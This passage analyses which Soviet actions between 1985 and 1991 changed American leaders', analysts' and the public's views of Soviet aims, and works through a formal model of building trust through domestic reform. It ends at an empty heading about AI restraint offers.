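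The two accounts differ on whether the troops would have gone in to fight for the Front or to rescue Soviet citizens. Baker's public comments fit Aboimov's version better. According to Blanton, Baker said on American television that same day that the United States would not object if the Soviet Union and its allies used force to help the Romanian revolutionaries. The White House issued a clarification on 25 December opposing any Soviet intervention.

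Garthoff saw Baker's remark as a striking sign of how far American thinking had changed. Seven months after Bush had demanded self-determination for Eastern Europe, his secretary of state was prepared to see Soviet troops enter Romania in support of a revolution. Matlock, however, came to suspect that some officials wanted a Soviet intervention to balance the American one in Panama. *Masterpieces of History*, a collection of documents on 1989, suggests more simply that the matter was urgent because Baker was expecting questions about Romania on television. Shevardnadze later called the American idea of a Soviet intervention "stupid".

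Moscow's refusal to intervene in Romania is useful evidence because, unusually, fear of the American reaction cannot explain it. Aboimov rejected the idea as soon as he heard that Washington would tolerate an intervention. But Moscow gave up little by refusing. It had no troops in Romania, and an invasion would have meant fighting in the middle of a civil conflict and made it harder to criticise the United States over Panama.

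### Killings in the Soviet republics

Gorbachev's government showed less restraint inside the Soviet Union. In April 1989, soldiers attacked a demonstration for independence in Tbilisi with sharpened spades and gas, killing about 20 people. Gorbachev denied ordering the attack. A commission of the new Soviet parliament investigated it and criticised the commanders, which would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. In a speech in Texas a month after the killings, Bush praised the Soviet Union for its "greater toleration of dissent".

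The violence in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, was much worse, and Gorbachev was clearly responsible for sending in the army. In January 1990 mobs there killed dozens of Armenians. A week later, after most of the killing had stopped, Soviet troops entered the city under a state of emergency that Gorbachev had approved, and killed more than 100 people. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, said the aim was to stop the nationalist Popular Front from taking power.

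A year later, on 13 January 1991, Soviet forces stormed the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence in March 1990. Fourteen civilians died. Gorbachev again denied giving the order, but he had threatened the Lithuanians for months and did not punish the commanders.

These killings contradict Matlock's later claim that Gorbachev was unwilling to use force to keep the Soviet system in power at home. They are weaker evidence against the claim that he had given up expansion, since a state can use force to hold itself together without threatening its neighbours. That description fits Baku but fits Vilnius less well, because the Soviet Union had annexed Lithuania by force in 1940 and the United States had never recognised the annexation. Lithuanians, and the United States as a legal matter, therefore regarded the soldiers at the Vilnius television tower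 as using force in an occupied country.

The killings in Baku and Vilnius came after Malta, so they could not have affected Bush's judgement in 1989, but they could have changed it later. After Vilnius he postponed a summit planned for February 1991, though his officials also cited the war in the Persian Gulf and unfinished work on an arms treaty. He went to Moscow that July, where he and Gorbachev signed the treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons.

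## Which evidence changed which minds

By July 1991, when Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, most American leaders, intelligence analysts and voters thought better of Soviet aims than they had in 1985. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by mid-1988, Bush's advisers did so only in late 1989, and Caspar Weinberger never did. These dates help narrow down the causes, because an event cannot persuade anyone before it happens or at least becomes likely.

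Yarhi-Milo traces the views of Reagan's cabinet and the intelligence agencies. Jack Matlock gave his own account in a conference paper, *Washington’s View of Gorbachev’s Perestroika* (2010). The CIA's *At Cold War’s End*, an official history that accompanies declassified estimates, covers the Bush years. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* compares the American public's answers from three dates.

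| Observer | Earlier view | When it changed | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Soviet aims expansionist; no break with the past by December 1985 | Gradually from 1987; publicly by 31 May 1988 | Missile treaty, exit permits, four summits, start of the Afghan withdrawal, reform theses |
| Shultz | Less hawkish than Reagan; doubted that Moscow sought world domination | Gradually from 1987 to mid-1988 | The same, and many meetings with Shevardnadze |
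| Weinberger | Soviet aims expansionist | Never | All of the events in this table |
| Bush, Baker and Scowcroft | Doubtful of Gorbachev's motives in early 1989 | Late 1989 | Soviet elections, Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe |
| US intelligence agencies | Traditional Soviet goals, new tactics | Divided in April 1989; revised from mid-1989 | Afghan withdrawal complete, troop cuts under way |
| American public | 49% called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in November 1985 and 43% did not | 32% did and 57% did not in December 1987 | Missile treaty signed, Sakharov and other prisoners free, a freer press |
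| West European publics | – | Gorbachev more popular than Western leaders by late 1989 | UN speech, troop cuts, Soviet restraint in Eastern Europe |

Reagan was glad in 1985 to have a healthy Soviet leader to negotiate with, but after a briefing that April he wrote in his diary that Gorbachev would be "as tough as any of their leaders". Shultz thought Gorbachev might be more dangerous than his predecessors because he lacked some of their faults. Scowcroft made nearly the same argument in 1989, after Shultz had dropped it.

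### The last two weeks of May 1988

Reagan's best-known change of mind came on 31 May 1988, during the Moscow summit, when a reporter asked whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. Reagan said no, that had been "another time, another era", and according to Matlock he credited Gorbachev with the change. Asked whether he could declare the Cold War over, he replied, "I think right now, of course."

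Several possible causes of this change fell within about two weeks of each other.

| Date in 1988 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan under the Geneva Accords |
| 27 May | The Senate approves the INF Treaty; Soviet newspapers publish the reform theses |
| 29 May | The Moscow summit begins |
| 31 May | Reagan says the evil empire belonged to another era |
| 28 June | The Communist Party conference opens |

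The arms treaty and the wider evidence from Afghanistan and the theses all came before Reagan's remark, so its date cannot show which of them did most to persuade him. They may also have worked together, with each making the others easier to believe.

Matlock gives the most weight to the theses, which he calls the most convincing sign that Gorbachev meant to make the country more democratic. He briefed Reagan on them in Helsinki a few days before the remark. He was well placed to judge their effect on Reagan, but his own briefing was part of what he was judging.

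A better argument for the theses is that they were unexpected. Gorbachev had signed the missile treaty in December and announced the date of the withdrawal in February. By March the intelligence agencies put the chance that he would delay or reverse the withdrawal at less than one in five. Reagan therefore learned little on 15 May that he did not already expect. But few people in Washington had expected the party to propose contested elections and independent courts. If anything changed Reagan's mind in the last week of May, it was most likely the theses.

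But Reagan may have mostly made up his mind by then. He made the remark on the day a reporter asked him, when he was a guest in Moscow and had good reason to be gracious. He had already softened the phrase in 1987, when he said he had meant it in 1983 because "previous leaders" had a programme of expansion. This suggests the theses completed a change that other evidence had started.

According to Yarhi-Milo, the first withdrawal from Afghanistan, which she dates to April 1988, and the party conference that spring convinced Reagan and Shultz. But the troops began to leave in May, after Pakistan and Afghanistan signed the accords in April. The conference opened on 28 June, four weeks after Reagan's remark, so it cannot have caused the remark.

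Her argument still holds if it relies on the theses instead of the conference, since they contained most of the same proposals, but the evidence is weaker because a published plan commits a government to less than a conference vote does. Reagan evidently did not wait for the vote. In a speech in London on 3 June he praised Gorbachev's "democratic reform" and called his efforts "cause for shaking the head in wonder". He was responding to promises, although the party had printed them in its newspapers and could not easily take them back.

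### Haas and the case for institutional reform

In *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, the political scientist Mark Haas (2007) tested what persuaded American leaders. He compared when senior members of the Reagan and Bush administrations changed their assessments of the Soviet threat with the timing of three kinds of Soviet change. If leaders were responding to Soviet weakness, their fears should have eased as Soviet power declined. If they were responding to foreign policy, their views should have changed after acts such as the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. If they cared most about what kind of state they faced, their views should have changed after reforms inside the Soviet Union.

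Haas found that Soviet reform best matched the dates when American leaders came to believe the Cold War was ending. They did so once they thought that Gorbachev held liberal values and that new institutions would probably protect those values. Most accepted that his liberalism was genuine only after he proposed major democratic changes; greater tolerance and more respect for basic human rights had not been enough to convince them.

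On this account, freeing Sakharov and letting more people emigrate could not have convinced Washington by themselves. A government can tolerate its critics for a year and then arrest them again, but doing so is harder once voters can remove officials and judges can refuse to convict. Consistent with this, Shultz and Matlock both later wrote that Gorbachev had not yet begun fundamental reform by the end of 1987.

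Smaller steps still mattered to Reagan. Late in 1987, people on the lists he had given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. He wrote in his memoirs that "we were at least seeing real deeds from Moscow", even though Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. Haas found that tolerance was not sufficient, which is consistent with it having some effect.

Soviet weakness is the least convincing explanation for the change in American views. Historians now know that the Soviet economy was failing, but in the late 1980s American defence officials believed that Moscow was modernising all parts of its nuclear forces and that the Warsaw Pact led NATO in almost every category of weapon. Reagan and Shultz lost much of their fear of the Soviet Union while their own experts were telling them that it was growing stronger.

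Haas's explanation is harder to separate from the one based on foreign policy. Reagan's change of mind cannot be used to separate them, because the theses, the treaty vote and the withdrawal came so close together. Bush and his advisers are a better test, since they judged the same government a year later, when the events were further apart.

Soviet institutional reform had gone a long way by the spring of 1989. The party conference had approved a new parliament, and in March voters had rejected senior officials. Yet Bush's advisers were still doubtful. According to the CIA history, Scowcroft complained that perestroika looked like the "Brezhnev system with a humanitarian paint job", because Moscow was still backing its clients in the Third World. Baker believed that Gorbachev's strategy depended on splitting NATO. The administration agreed that Gorbachev was genuine only late in 1989, after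 Moscow had let Poland's communists lose power and Hungary's agree to multi-party elections.

The timing of the Bush team's change of mind fits Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe better than it fits Soviet reform. Haas could answer that Bush's advisers noticed the reforms but doubted they would last. Scowcroft kept asking how long Gorbachev could stay in power, and in Haas's account leaders had to believe that institutions would protect the new values. But the reforms were hardly safer at the end of 1989 than in the spring, and by then CIA analysts had grown more pessimistic about Gorbachev's future.

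Bush was Reagan's vice-president in May 1988 and saw the same theses, treaty and withdrawal. The two men drew different conclusions, which shows how much depended on the observer. Matlock describes Bush's advisers as "realists" who cared more about unsettled quarrels than about changes of attitude.

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, also looks to domestic politics, but he argues that American officials believe a reassuring act when the leader behind it endangers his own position, for instance by defying the army. He tested this on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, from an arms proposal in May 1955 to the troop cuts of December 1988, and concludes that the record supports it. The 1988 cut of 500,000 soldiers certainly offended powerful people in Moscow, but it is his only case from Gorbachev's years. He did not examine the INF Treaty, the Afghan withdrawal or the elections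 as separate cases, so his study cannot show whether arms moves or wider conduct did more to reassure American officials.

### Meetings and personal impressions

Yarhi-Milo asked what kinds of evidence leaders and intelligence agencies use to judge a rival. She read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed former officials, and compared Reagan's second term with Carter's presidency and with British views of Nazi Germany. She tested whether observers go by a rival's costly behaviour (such as leaving a war), by its weapons, or by whatever evidence suits their existing beliefs, their experience or the habits of their organisation.

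Reagan and Shultz rarely cited Soviet weapons as evidence of Soviet aims. They relied on Soviet behaviour and on their own impressions of the people they met. Yarhi-Milo counts signing arms treaties as behaviour, so this does not settle whether conduct outside arms control mattered more. She calls Gorbachev's acceptance of the American terms for the INF Treaty a major reason why Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider in 1987, which fits Kydd's view of the treaty as the first important costly signal. In her account, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the political reforms completed the change.

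Personal impressions mattered because they were vivid. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and described the result as "something very close to a friendship". Barbara Farnham, who studied how Reagan stopped seeing the Soviet Union as a threat, concluded that for him "personal experience counted for everything". Yarhi-Milo adds that Reagan was open to information that contradicted his beliefs and had great faith in his powers of persuasion. Shultz and Shevardnadze also came to trust each other. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Weinberger as defence secretary, thought these relationships had led to "the gradual building of trust" between the two governments.

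An expansionist leader gives up nothing by holding a friendly meeting, so in theory such a meeting should persuade nobody. Reagan's own record suggests that friendly meetings were not enough to persuade him. He liked Gorbachev from their first summit in November 1985, yet a month later he still saw no break with traditional Soviet goals. He changed his mind only when Gorbachev began to act. The meetings probably made him more willing to see those acts as sincere.

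They also let Gorbachev learn what Reagan wanted. When Gorbachev took some of the steps Reagan had been asking for since 1987, Reagan saw them as answers to his requests. A few exit permits could therefore impress him more than they should have, given how little Moscow gave up by granting them.

Reagan's impression of Gorbachev turned out to be right, but trust of this kind can go wrong. At the Washington summit Reagan was satisfied with Gorbachev's private promise to stop sending weapons to Nicaragua, yet Soviet-made arms were still arriving there in 1989. Yarhi-Milo's British case is far worse. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain trusted his own impression and wrote that Hitler had seemed "a man who could be relied upon", but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

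Weinberger saw the same Soviet acts as Reagan but had much less contact with Soviet leaders. Yarhi-Milo suggests that this may be one reason he did not change his mind, along with a natural reluctance to accept evidence against his beliefs. The more important reason may be that he cared above all whether Gorbachev was still a communist. In 2002 he was still complaining that Gorbachev was "a committed Communist". Reagan also described Gorbachev as a dedicated communist but liked him anyway. By Weinberger's standard, neither scrapping missiles nor freeing prisoners was evidence of peaceful aims. He had also left office in November 1987, so he never had to decide how to respond to the events of the next two years.

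### How the intelligence agencies reasoned

Late in 1987, according to Matlock, the agencies wrote that Gorbachev's programme could bring the biggest changes in Soviet institutions since the late 1920s. They gave him one chance in three of achieving what they called systemic reform, and rated his chance of moving to democratic socialism "virtually nil". But they thought his aims abroad were the usual ones: to protect the Soviet Union, extend its influence and advance communism. In their view, he had merely found that pragmatic diplomacy served these aims better than military threats.

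They therefore thought Soviet economic and political reform had little bearing on foreign policy. But according to Matlock, Reagan believed that a democratic Soviet Union would not threaten its neighbours even if it became stronger.

The agencies judged Soviet aims mainly by weapons. In December 1988 they reported that, judging by spending, purchases, deployments and exercises, Gorbachev's campaign had not yet changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. The CIA history defends them on the ground that a new policy takes years to show in nuclear forces, because the missiles arriving in 1988 resulted from decisions made long before. This is fair, but it also means their method could detect a change of aims only after a long delay.

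Soviet military moves were the evidence that persuaded the intelligence agencies' analysts, but only once troops and tanks had begun to leave. In 1985 the agencies estimated that the Warsaw Pact had enough supplies in Central Europe for an offensive of 60 to 90 days. By 1989 they had cut that to 30 to 45 days. That September they thought they could give four or five weeks' warning of the kind of attack Soviet planners preferred, considerably more than in 1984.

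Like the leaders, some analysts looked beyond weapons counts to Soviet conduct. In the divided estimate of April 1989, the more hopeful analysts cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Moscow's growing tolerance of power-sharing in Eastern Europe. Their disagreement with their colleagues was serious enough that the estimate described it in the main text rather than in the usual footnote.

Yarhi-Milo dates the agencies' change of view to the middle of 1989. But she also cites the estimate NIE 11-14-89 as proof that five days after the Berlin Wall opened they still considered the Warsaw Pact hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack. The CIA history lists the same estimate under February 1989. If February is right, the analysts wrote it before the Polish election and the opening of the Wall, so it does not show that they ignored either event. February also fits better with her finding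 that they had revised their views by the summer.

Reagan and Shultz set policy without waiting for the intelligence agencies. Shultz later said that he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union, and he and Reagan relied on what they learned from Gorbachev and Shevardnadze.

### What the polls measured

The Los Angeles Times asked Americans three times whether the Soviet Union was "an evil empire that threatens our moral and religious values".

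| Date | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 1984 | 55% | 38% |
| November 1985 | 49% | 43% |
| December 1987 | 32% | 57% |

Most Americans had therefore given up the phrase more than five months before Reagan did. Neither the theses nor the start of the withdrawal can explain this, because both came later. The INF Treaty is an obvious possible cause. The pollsters interviewed 1,826 adults over five nights starting on 10 December, about the time Gorbachev left Washington after signing the treaty. But their results also reflected the good mood after a successful summit, and by then Americans had seen a year of prisoner releases and a bolder Soviet press.

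American hostility toward the Soviet Union began to decline before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, a review of polls from Reagan's first years in office, found that American ratings of communism had worsened since the early 1970s. *Trends and Patterns in Americans' Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union* (1989), which covers surveys going back to 1937, found that hostility peaked in 1982 and 1983 and then declined until 1988.

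Gorbachev gained support mostly from people who previously had no opinion of him. Between November 1985 and December 1987, his favourable rating rose from 33 to 58 per cent, while the share of people who were unsure fell from 49 to about 26 per cent. His unfavourable rating hardly changed, falling from 18 to 16 per cent.

Americans who liked Gorbachev did not necessarily trust his government. In the December 1987 poll, 72 per cent wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty and 11 per cent did not, but nearly half wanted to be completely certain that Moscow was obeying it. People favoured more inspections by three to one. They also thought, by 47 per cent to 36, that Reagan should have insisted on cuts in Soviet conventional forces before signing, and, by 43 to 38, that he should have insisted that Moscow withdraw from Afghanistan and other regional wars. The public thus wanted both more arms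 concessions and better Soviet conduct, with only a slight preference for the arms concessions.

The wording of a question could also change the answer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Poll Finds Positive Feelings* described a poll commissioned that month by Newsweek and the Soviet press agency Novosti, in which 63 per cent of Americans felt friendly towards the Soviets but 75 per cent had negative feelings about the Kremlin. The newspaper's *The Nation : Shift Found in American View of Soviets* reported that the pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who had combined surveys with public forums in four cities, concluded in 1988 that Americans did not want "instant detente".

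American opinion of the Soviet Union fell in June 1989, the month the Chinese army shot demonstrators in Beijing, although Moscow had done nothing to cause the drop. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll : Americans’ High Regard for China Abruptly Sours* reported that favourable and unfavourable views of the Soviet Union were about equal. Three months earlier, Gallup had found twice as many favourable views as unfavourable ones. Some of the difference may come from how the two pollsters asked the question, but the newspaper's polling director thought the shootings had reminded Americans how repressive communism could be. In the same poll, 44 per cent believed communism was really changing and moving towards democracy, while 41 per cent saw no real change.

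If he was right, people were judging Soviet intentions partly by the conduct of another communist government. This would make some sense if they had been wondering what any such government would do when crowds demanded democracy. Moscow showed what it would do that autumn, when it kept its troops in East Germany in their barracks.

By 1990 Americans ranked the Soviet Union fourth in favourability among the countries in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1990 Chicago Council Survey*, and Gorbachev was about as popular with them as Bush. The council feared that the use of troops in the Baltic republics would change this. But a Gallup poll in late January 1991, after the killings in Vilnius, found that Americans still had a generally positive view of Gorbachev.

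West Europeans warmed to Gorbachev even more. According to the CIA history, by late 1989 he was more popular in European polls than any Western leader of the twentieth century. That must be an exaggeration, since there were no such polls for the first third of the century. Popularity is also a poor guide to whether West Europeans would have relied on his promises. American officials feared that enthusiasm for Gorbachev would make NATO's voters careless about defence.

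### Experiments on sceptical observers

Weinberger's refusal to change his mind fits a general finding about how people treat evidence. *The Price of Peace* (2019), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun, reports two survey experiments on members of the American public, based on the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people who became more trusting were mostly those who had been least worried initially. A costly signal could therefore move observers' views further apart, although in standard theory it should bring them closer together.

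*Quick on the Draw*, an experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If people reacted to real events in the same way, a government could lose trust with a small mobilisation and fail to win it back with a large troop cut. Gorbachev's promise to disband 500,000 troops would then have done little by itself to persuade ordinary Americans.

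These results fit Weinberger and Scowcroft better than they fit the public of the 1980s. In December 1987 both Republicans and Democrats rejected the "evil empire" label, so that year's events had not divided them as the Iran experiments would suggest. Republicans also said by 78 per cent to 7 that Reagan had not betrayed his earliest supporters by signing the treaty. One likely reason is that they were hearing about Soviet change from a president known to be firmly anti-communist. Participants in the experiments also read about a single act, whereas Americans had by then watched Gorbachev for nearly three years.

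### Rosato's doubts

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Sebastian Rosato argues that Washington and Moscow gained little trust in each other as the Cold War ended, and stayed uncertain about each other's intentions throughout. He holds that great powers can hardly ever be confident that their rivals have peaceful aims, because intentions are hidden and can change.

American policy gives him some support. In May 1989 Bush said that nuclear deterrence would remain the basis of American defence. Later that year his advisers agreed that Gorbachev was genuine, but they still wanted to reduce the Soviet presence in Eastern Europe and bring a united Germany into NATO. They also doubted that Gorbachev would last, and hurried to conclude agreements that would bind his successors. The administration could do all this while thinking well of Gorbachev, but it was not relying on his goodwill.

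However, Rosato sets a high standard. An observer who raises his estimate of the chance that a rival is peaceful from 10 per cent to 70 per cent has changed his mind a great deal, but would still be wise to ask for inspectors. Reagan's diary and memoirs record a change of this kind, as does Bush's later statement that Malta had made him confident that Gorbachev was "sincere in his efforts to match his words with actions". Rosato's evidence shows that neither government became certain of the other, but Gorbachev's actions could still have altered their estimates.

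## Why reform at home can persuade a rival abroad

A freer press and contested elections removed no missiles, so if Gorbachev's reforms changed American estimates of his aims, the reason isn't obvious. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, the 2026 article by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that Penn State summarised, offers an explanation. It uses a formal model to show how a government that would not dare to disarm can reveal its aims through choices at home.

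### Why deep distrust blocks a sincere arms cut

In the model, two states face each other twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to show restraint or cheat. The first round lets each state learn about the other. The second represents a bigger decision, such as whether to end an arms race.

| What happens in a round | Value to a security-seeking state | Value to an expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
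| Both show restraint | 1 | 1 |
| It cheats a restrained rival | L (−0.1 in the main example) | H (1.5) |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| The rival cheats it | −k (−0.9) | −k (−0.9) |

Suppose a security-seeking state thinks there is a one in ten chance that its rival is security-seeking too, and the two rounds matter equally. If it cuts its arms in the first round, it has a one in ten chance of gaining 1 and a nine in ten chance of losing 0.9, for an average loss of 0.71. If it keeps its arms, it loses only 0.01 on average. Cutting therefore leaves it about 0.70 worse off in the first round, and it can expect to gain only 0.10 in the second, because it will find a willing partner only one time in ten.

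So it keeps its weapons, and an equally suspicious security-seeking rival does the same. Neither learns anything about the other.

### Payoff independence

McManus and her coauthors add payoff independence, written β, to this standard model. It measures how little a state's gain or loss from a choice depends on its rival's response, on a scale from 0 to 1. An arms cut is close to 0 because its value depends heavily on whether the rival cuts too. Welfare or land reform is close to 1. Press freedom falls in between, since a foreign government might use a freer press to spread propaganda.

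A reform can harm the ruler who makes it, and he might lose his job, for reasons that have little to do with how the rival responds.

The threshold in the article comes from the worst case, in which the rival is certain to cheat. A share β of the payoff is then safe, and the reforming state receives it as if the rival had shown restraint. The rest is at the rival's mercy. Reform is worth β − (1 − β)k to a security-seeking state, and refusing to reform is worth βL. Reform is the better choice if:

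β − (1 − β)k > βL

β(1 + k − L) > k

β > k/(1 + k − L)

With k = 0.9 and L = −0.1, the threshold is 0.9/2, or 0.45.

| β | Value of reform if the rival cheats | Value of refusing if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.10 |

If independence is above 0.45, a security-seeking state will reform even if it is sure that its rival will take advantage, while below that level it needs some trust. It would also need a trust level of 0.45 before cutting its arms in a one-round game, so independence works as a substitute for trust.

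McManus and her coauthors write that the threshold falls as k and L rise, but in their formula it rises. If k rises to 2, the threshold rises to 2/3.1, or about 0.65. If k stays at 0.9 and L rises to 0.5, the threshold becomes about 0.64. The formula also makes more sense than their description, because the more a state would suffer from exploitation, or gain by holding back, the better protected a reform must be before the state will risk it. The error does not affect their main result.

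Because domestic reforms are separate from the arms rivalry, a government also has less of an excuse for refusing them. It can plausibly say that it won't scrap missiles because it fears its rival, whether or not that is the real reason, but it is harder to blame a foreign threat for keeping a novelist's work out of print.

An expansionist state might still reform in order to deceive. With β = 0.6 and the same one in ten chance that its rival is security-seeking, it would lose about 0.64 on average in the first round by pretending. It would gain 1.5 in the second round by cheating a rival it had fooled, but only one time in ten, so its average gain would be 0.15, which is less than the loss. If the chance were one in two, the average gain would be 0.75 and the loss 0.58, so deception would be worthwhile. Reform is therefore most informative when trust is low, as it was in 1985.

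### The link between domestic and foreign aims

The last calculation assumes that expansionist states dislike reform at home. If they liked it as much as security-seeking states do, both would reform, and reform would not help the rival tell them apart. Independence lets a government act on its domestic preferences, but those preferences are evidence about its foreign policy only if the two are correlated.

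McManus and her coauthors find that reform can build trust even if it is only moderately correlated with security-seeking aims, though a weaker correlation provides less evidence. If 90 per cent of security-seeking governments and 10 per cent of expansionist ones would free the press, an observer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a state was security-seeking would raise that estimate to 50 per cent after the reform. With figures of 70 and 40 per cent, the estimate would rise only to 16 per cent. That would not justify relying on the rival's restraint, but it might justify a modest arms agreement that had looked too risky before.

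On this account, a domestic choice reassures observers when it suggests aims compatible with their own, so liberal reforms do not always reassure. For example, European officials would probably become warier of Turkey if its government expanded the role of Islam in public life, while officials in Islamist states might become more trusting.

### Why a large reform can come first

A reform also has to matter enough for a rival to notice it and for an insincere state to dislike making it. In the example with β = 0.6, an expansionist state would start to pretend it was not expansionist if the second round became more than about four times as important as the first. Freeing one prisoner to obtain a large arms deal could meet that condition.

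An arms cut can also be too large to risk, and Kydd's middle range between that and a cut too small to be informative can be very narrow. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used and a one in ten chance that the rival is peaceful, the first step would have to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of what is at stake later. No government can measure the importance of a missile cut that precisely, and its rival may not notice a few missing missiles among routine changes.

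In an experiment by Yoder and Haynes, pairs of peaceful players with low initial trust failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the stakes were moderate. These players had been told there was a one in three chance that the other was peaceful, which was more hopeful than Washington's view of Moscow in the early 1980s. The experiment supports the claim that low trust can prevent peaceful rivals from cooperating, but it did not test whether domestic reform can overcome that distrust, because the players had no equivalent of it.

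The upper limit no longer applies to a reform above the independence threshold. A security-seeking state prefers to make such a reform even if the rival takes advantage, and a bigger reform strengthens that preference. McManus and her coauthors conclude that deeply distrustful rivals can begin with a dramatic change at home and then move on to arms agreements. They think this might one day help the United States and China.

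### The Soviet case

The paper applies the model to Gorbachev by arguing that both governments wanted to end the Cold War but trusted each other too little to start with arms cuts. Soviet leaders expected glasnost to reduce corruption and improve efficiency whatever the West did. New laws permitted private businesses in 1986, let state enterprises set their output by demand in 1987 and allowed cooperatives in 1988. These changes were large by Soviet standards, and Western leaders who saw the Cold War as a contest between political systems had reason to connect them with foreign policy.

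On this account, reform began to build trust and the INF Treaty then added to it. When Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, he and Gorbachev discussed the Soviet economy at length, and a historian cited in the paper thinks this helped make the missile treaty possible. After signing it that December, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Americans' great interest in perestroika showed that the "image of the enemy" attached to the Soviet Union was beginning to crumble. But he had also just agreed to scrap more missiles than the United States, which gave Americans another good reason to welcome him warmly.

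The order of events fits the theory less well than its proponents suggest. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and agreed at the Stockholm conference in 1986 to accept inspectors, both before he freed Sakharov. The model does not predict that a state will make sincere arms moves if it expects its rival to exploit them, unless the exploitation would do little harm.

An arms cut probably would have done the Soviet Union little harm, given the size of its nuclear arsenal. If that harm, k, is 0.1 instead of 0.9, a security-seeking state will cut its arms in a single round as long as it sees at least about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is peaceful. A large arsenal can therefore make some arms concessions nearly as safe as domestic reform, so Gorbachev did not have to start with reform.

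Soviet reforms were also less independent of Western behaviour than the theory requires. The leadership kept jamming Radio Liberty until November 1988, evidently because it feared how a foreign station could influence Soviet listeners, although McManus and her coauthors see little sign that Moscow feared its new openness would be exploited. They also rely on the rise in exit visas for Soviet Jews, which they overstate about fourfold.

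The Vienna bargain also made reform less independent by linking human rights to arms talks. This linkage lowers β because the value of reform now depends on what the West gives in return, and it gives even an expansionist government a reason to reform.

Reforms that Gorbachev made for purely domestic reasons avoid this problem. But the domestic motives that make a reform safe to carry out can also make it hard for a rival to interpret. Robert Gates, for example, was suspicious of Soviet economic reform.

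Contested elections were clearer evidence, but they came late. Gorbachev did not propose the democratic changes that Haas considers decisive until 1988, after he had signed the INF Treaty. Earlier, smaller reforms could still have helped start the process, as Shultz's remarks about Sakharov suggest, but they cannot have been the main persuasive evidence.

McManus and her coauthors also count Soviet restraint towards Baltic separatists as a reassuring domestic choice, although Soviet forces killed 14 civilians in Vilnius in January 1991. By their own theory, those killings should have reduced American trust.

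### South Korea, 1961

They offer their other case to show that repression can reassure a democracy. In May 1961 army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew South Korea's elected government. Park had previously had communist ties, and American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a long-term communist agent. Park, however, expected the Americans to support a government that proved itself anti-communist.

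In such a lopsided case, the model has one state go first and accept that the other will not respond at once. Washington would have wasted its aid and embarrassed itself by backing a secret communist. Park could suppress communists and reorganise the economy for his own reasons, and he did both while the Americans waited. In November, President John F. Kennedy received him at the White House. South Korea later sent soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam.

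American documents from that year support only part of this account. In July the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1961) accepted only as a "working hypothesis" that the new leaders were essentially anti-communist, and asked the embassy to keep looking for evidence either way. That same week the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, publicly welcomed an amnesty in which Park's government had pardoned 1,293 prisoners. The embassy had been urging this kind of clemency.

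By late October Berger was more hopeful. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*, he praised the government's energy, its campaign against corruption and its greater vigilance against communist subversion. But he listed the Korean intelligence agency's midnight arrests, wire-tapping and reported use of force to extract confessions among the dangers to the government's stability. He and his colleagues were encouraged by their access to Park and other leaders, who often listened to American advice. A week later Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Park that his efforts against corruption had greatly impressed Washington, according to a State Department record.

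The government's anti-communism and reforms reassured these officials, but the methods of its secret police worried them. The case is stronger evidence that an authoritarian government can win American trust than that repression helps it do so.

Park's responsiveness to American advice also makes his choices look less independent. His country relied heavily on American aid, so an ambitious officer with no firm convictions would have had reason to adopt the same policies. The State Department had warned in July that the opportunism and thirst for power behind the coup might grow stronger with time.

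Repression can also make a leader seem more willing to use force, which may reassure an ally but alarm a rival. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, asked survey participants how likely various leaders were to stand firm in an international crisis. Violently suppressing protests raised a leader's reputation for resolve as much as having fought in an earlier crisis, although a supplementary experiment did not find any single domestic choice to be that informative. Park's crackdown could reassure Washington partly because the two governments already had a common enemy, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev did not.

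### The problem of hindsight

McManus and her coauthors do not list domestic acts that always build trust, because they think the effect depends on context. This makes their theory hard to refute. If a rival becomes more trusting after a reform, a scholar can conclude that the reform was correlated with peaceful aims. If the rival does not, the scholar can conclude that there was no such correlation. A fair test needs evidence of what observers believed before the reform.

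Sakharov argued in 1975 that international confidence required an open society, and Reagan, in a directive of January 1983, traced Soviet aggressiveness to the country's internal system. So years before Gorbachev attempted political reform, both men expected it to matter. The American intelligence agencies did not, which helps explain why reform persuaded Reagan sooner than it persuaded their analysts.

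## 2023 to 2026: whether AI restraint offers need backing from wider conduct

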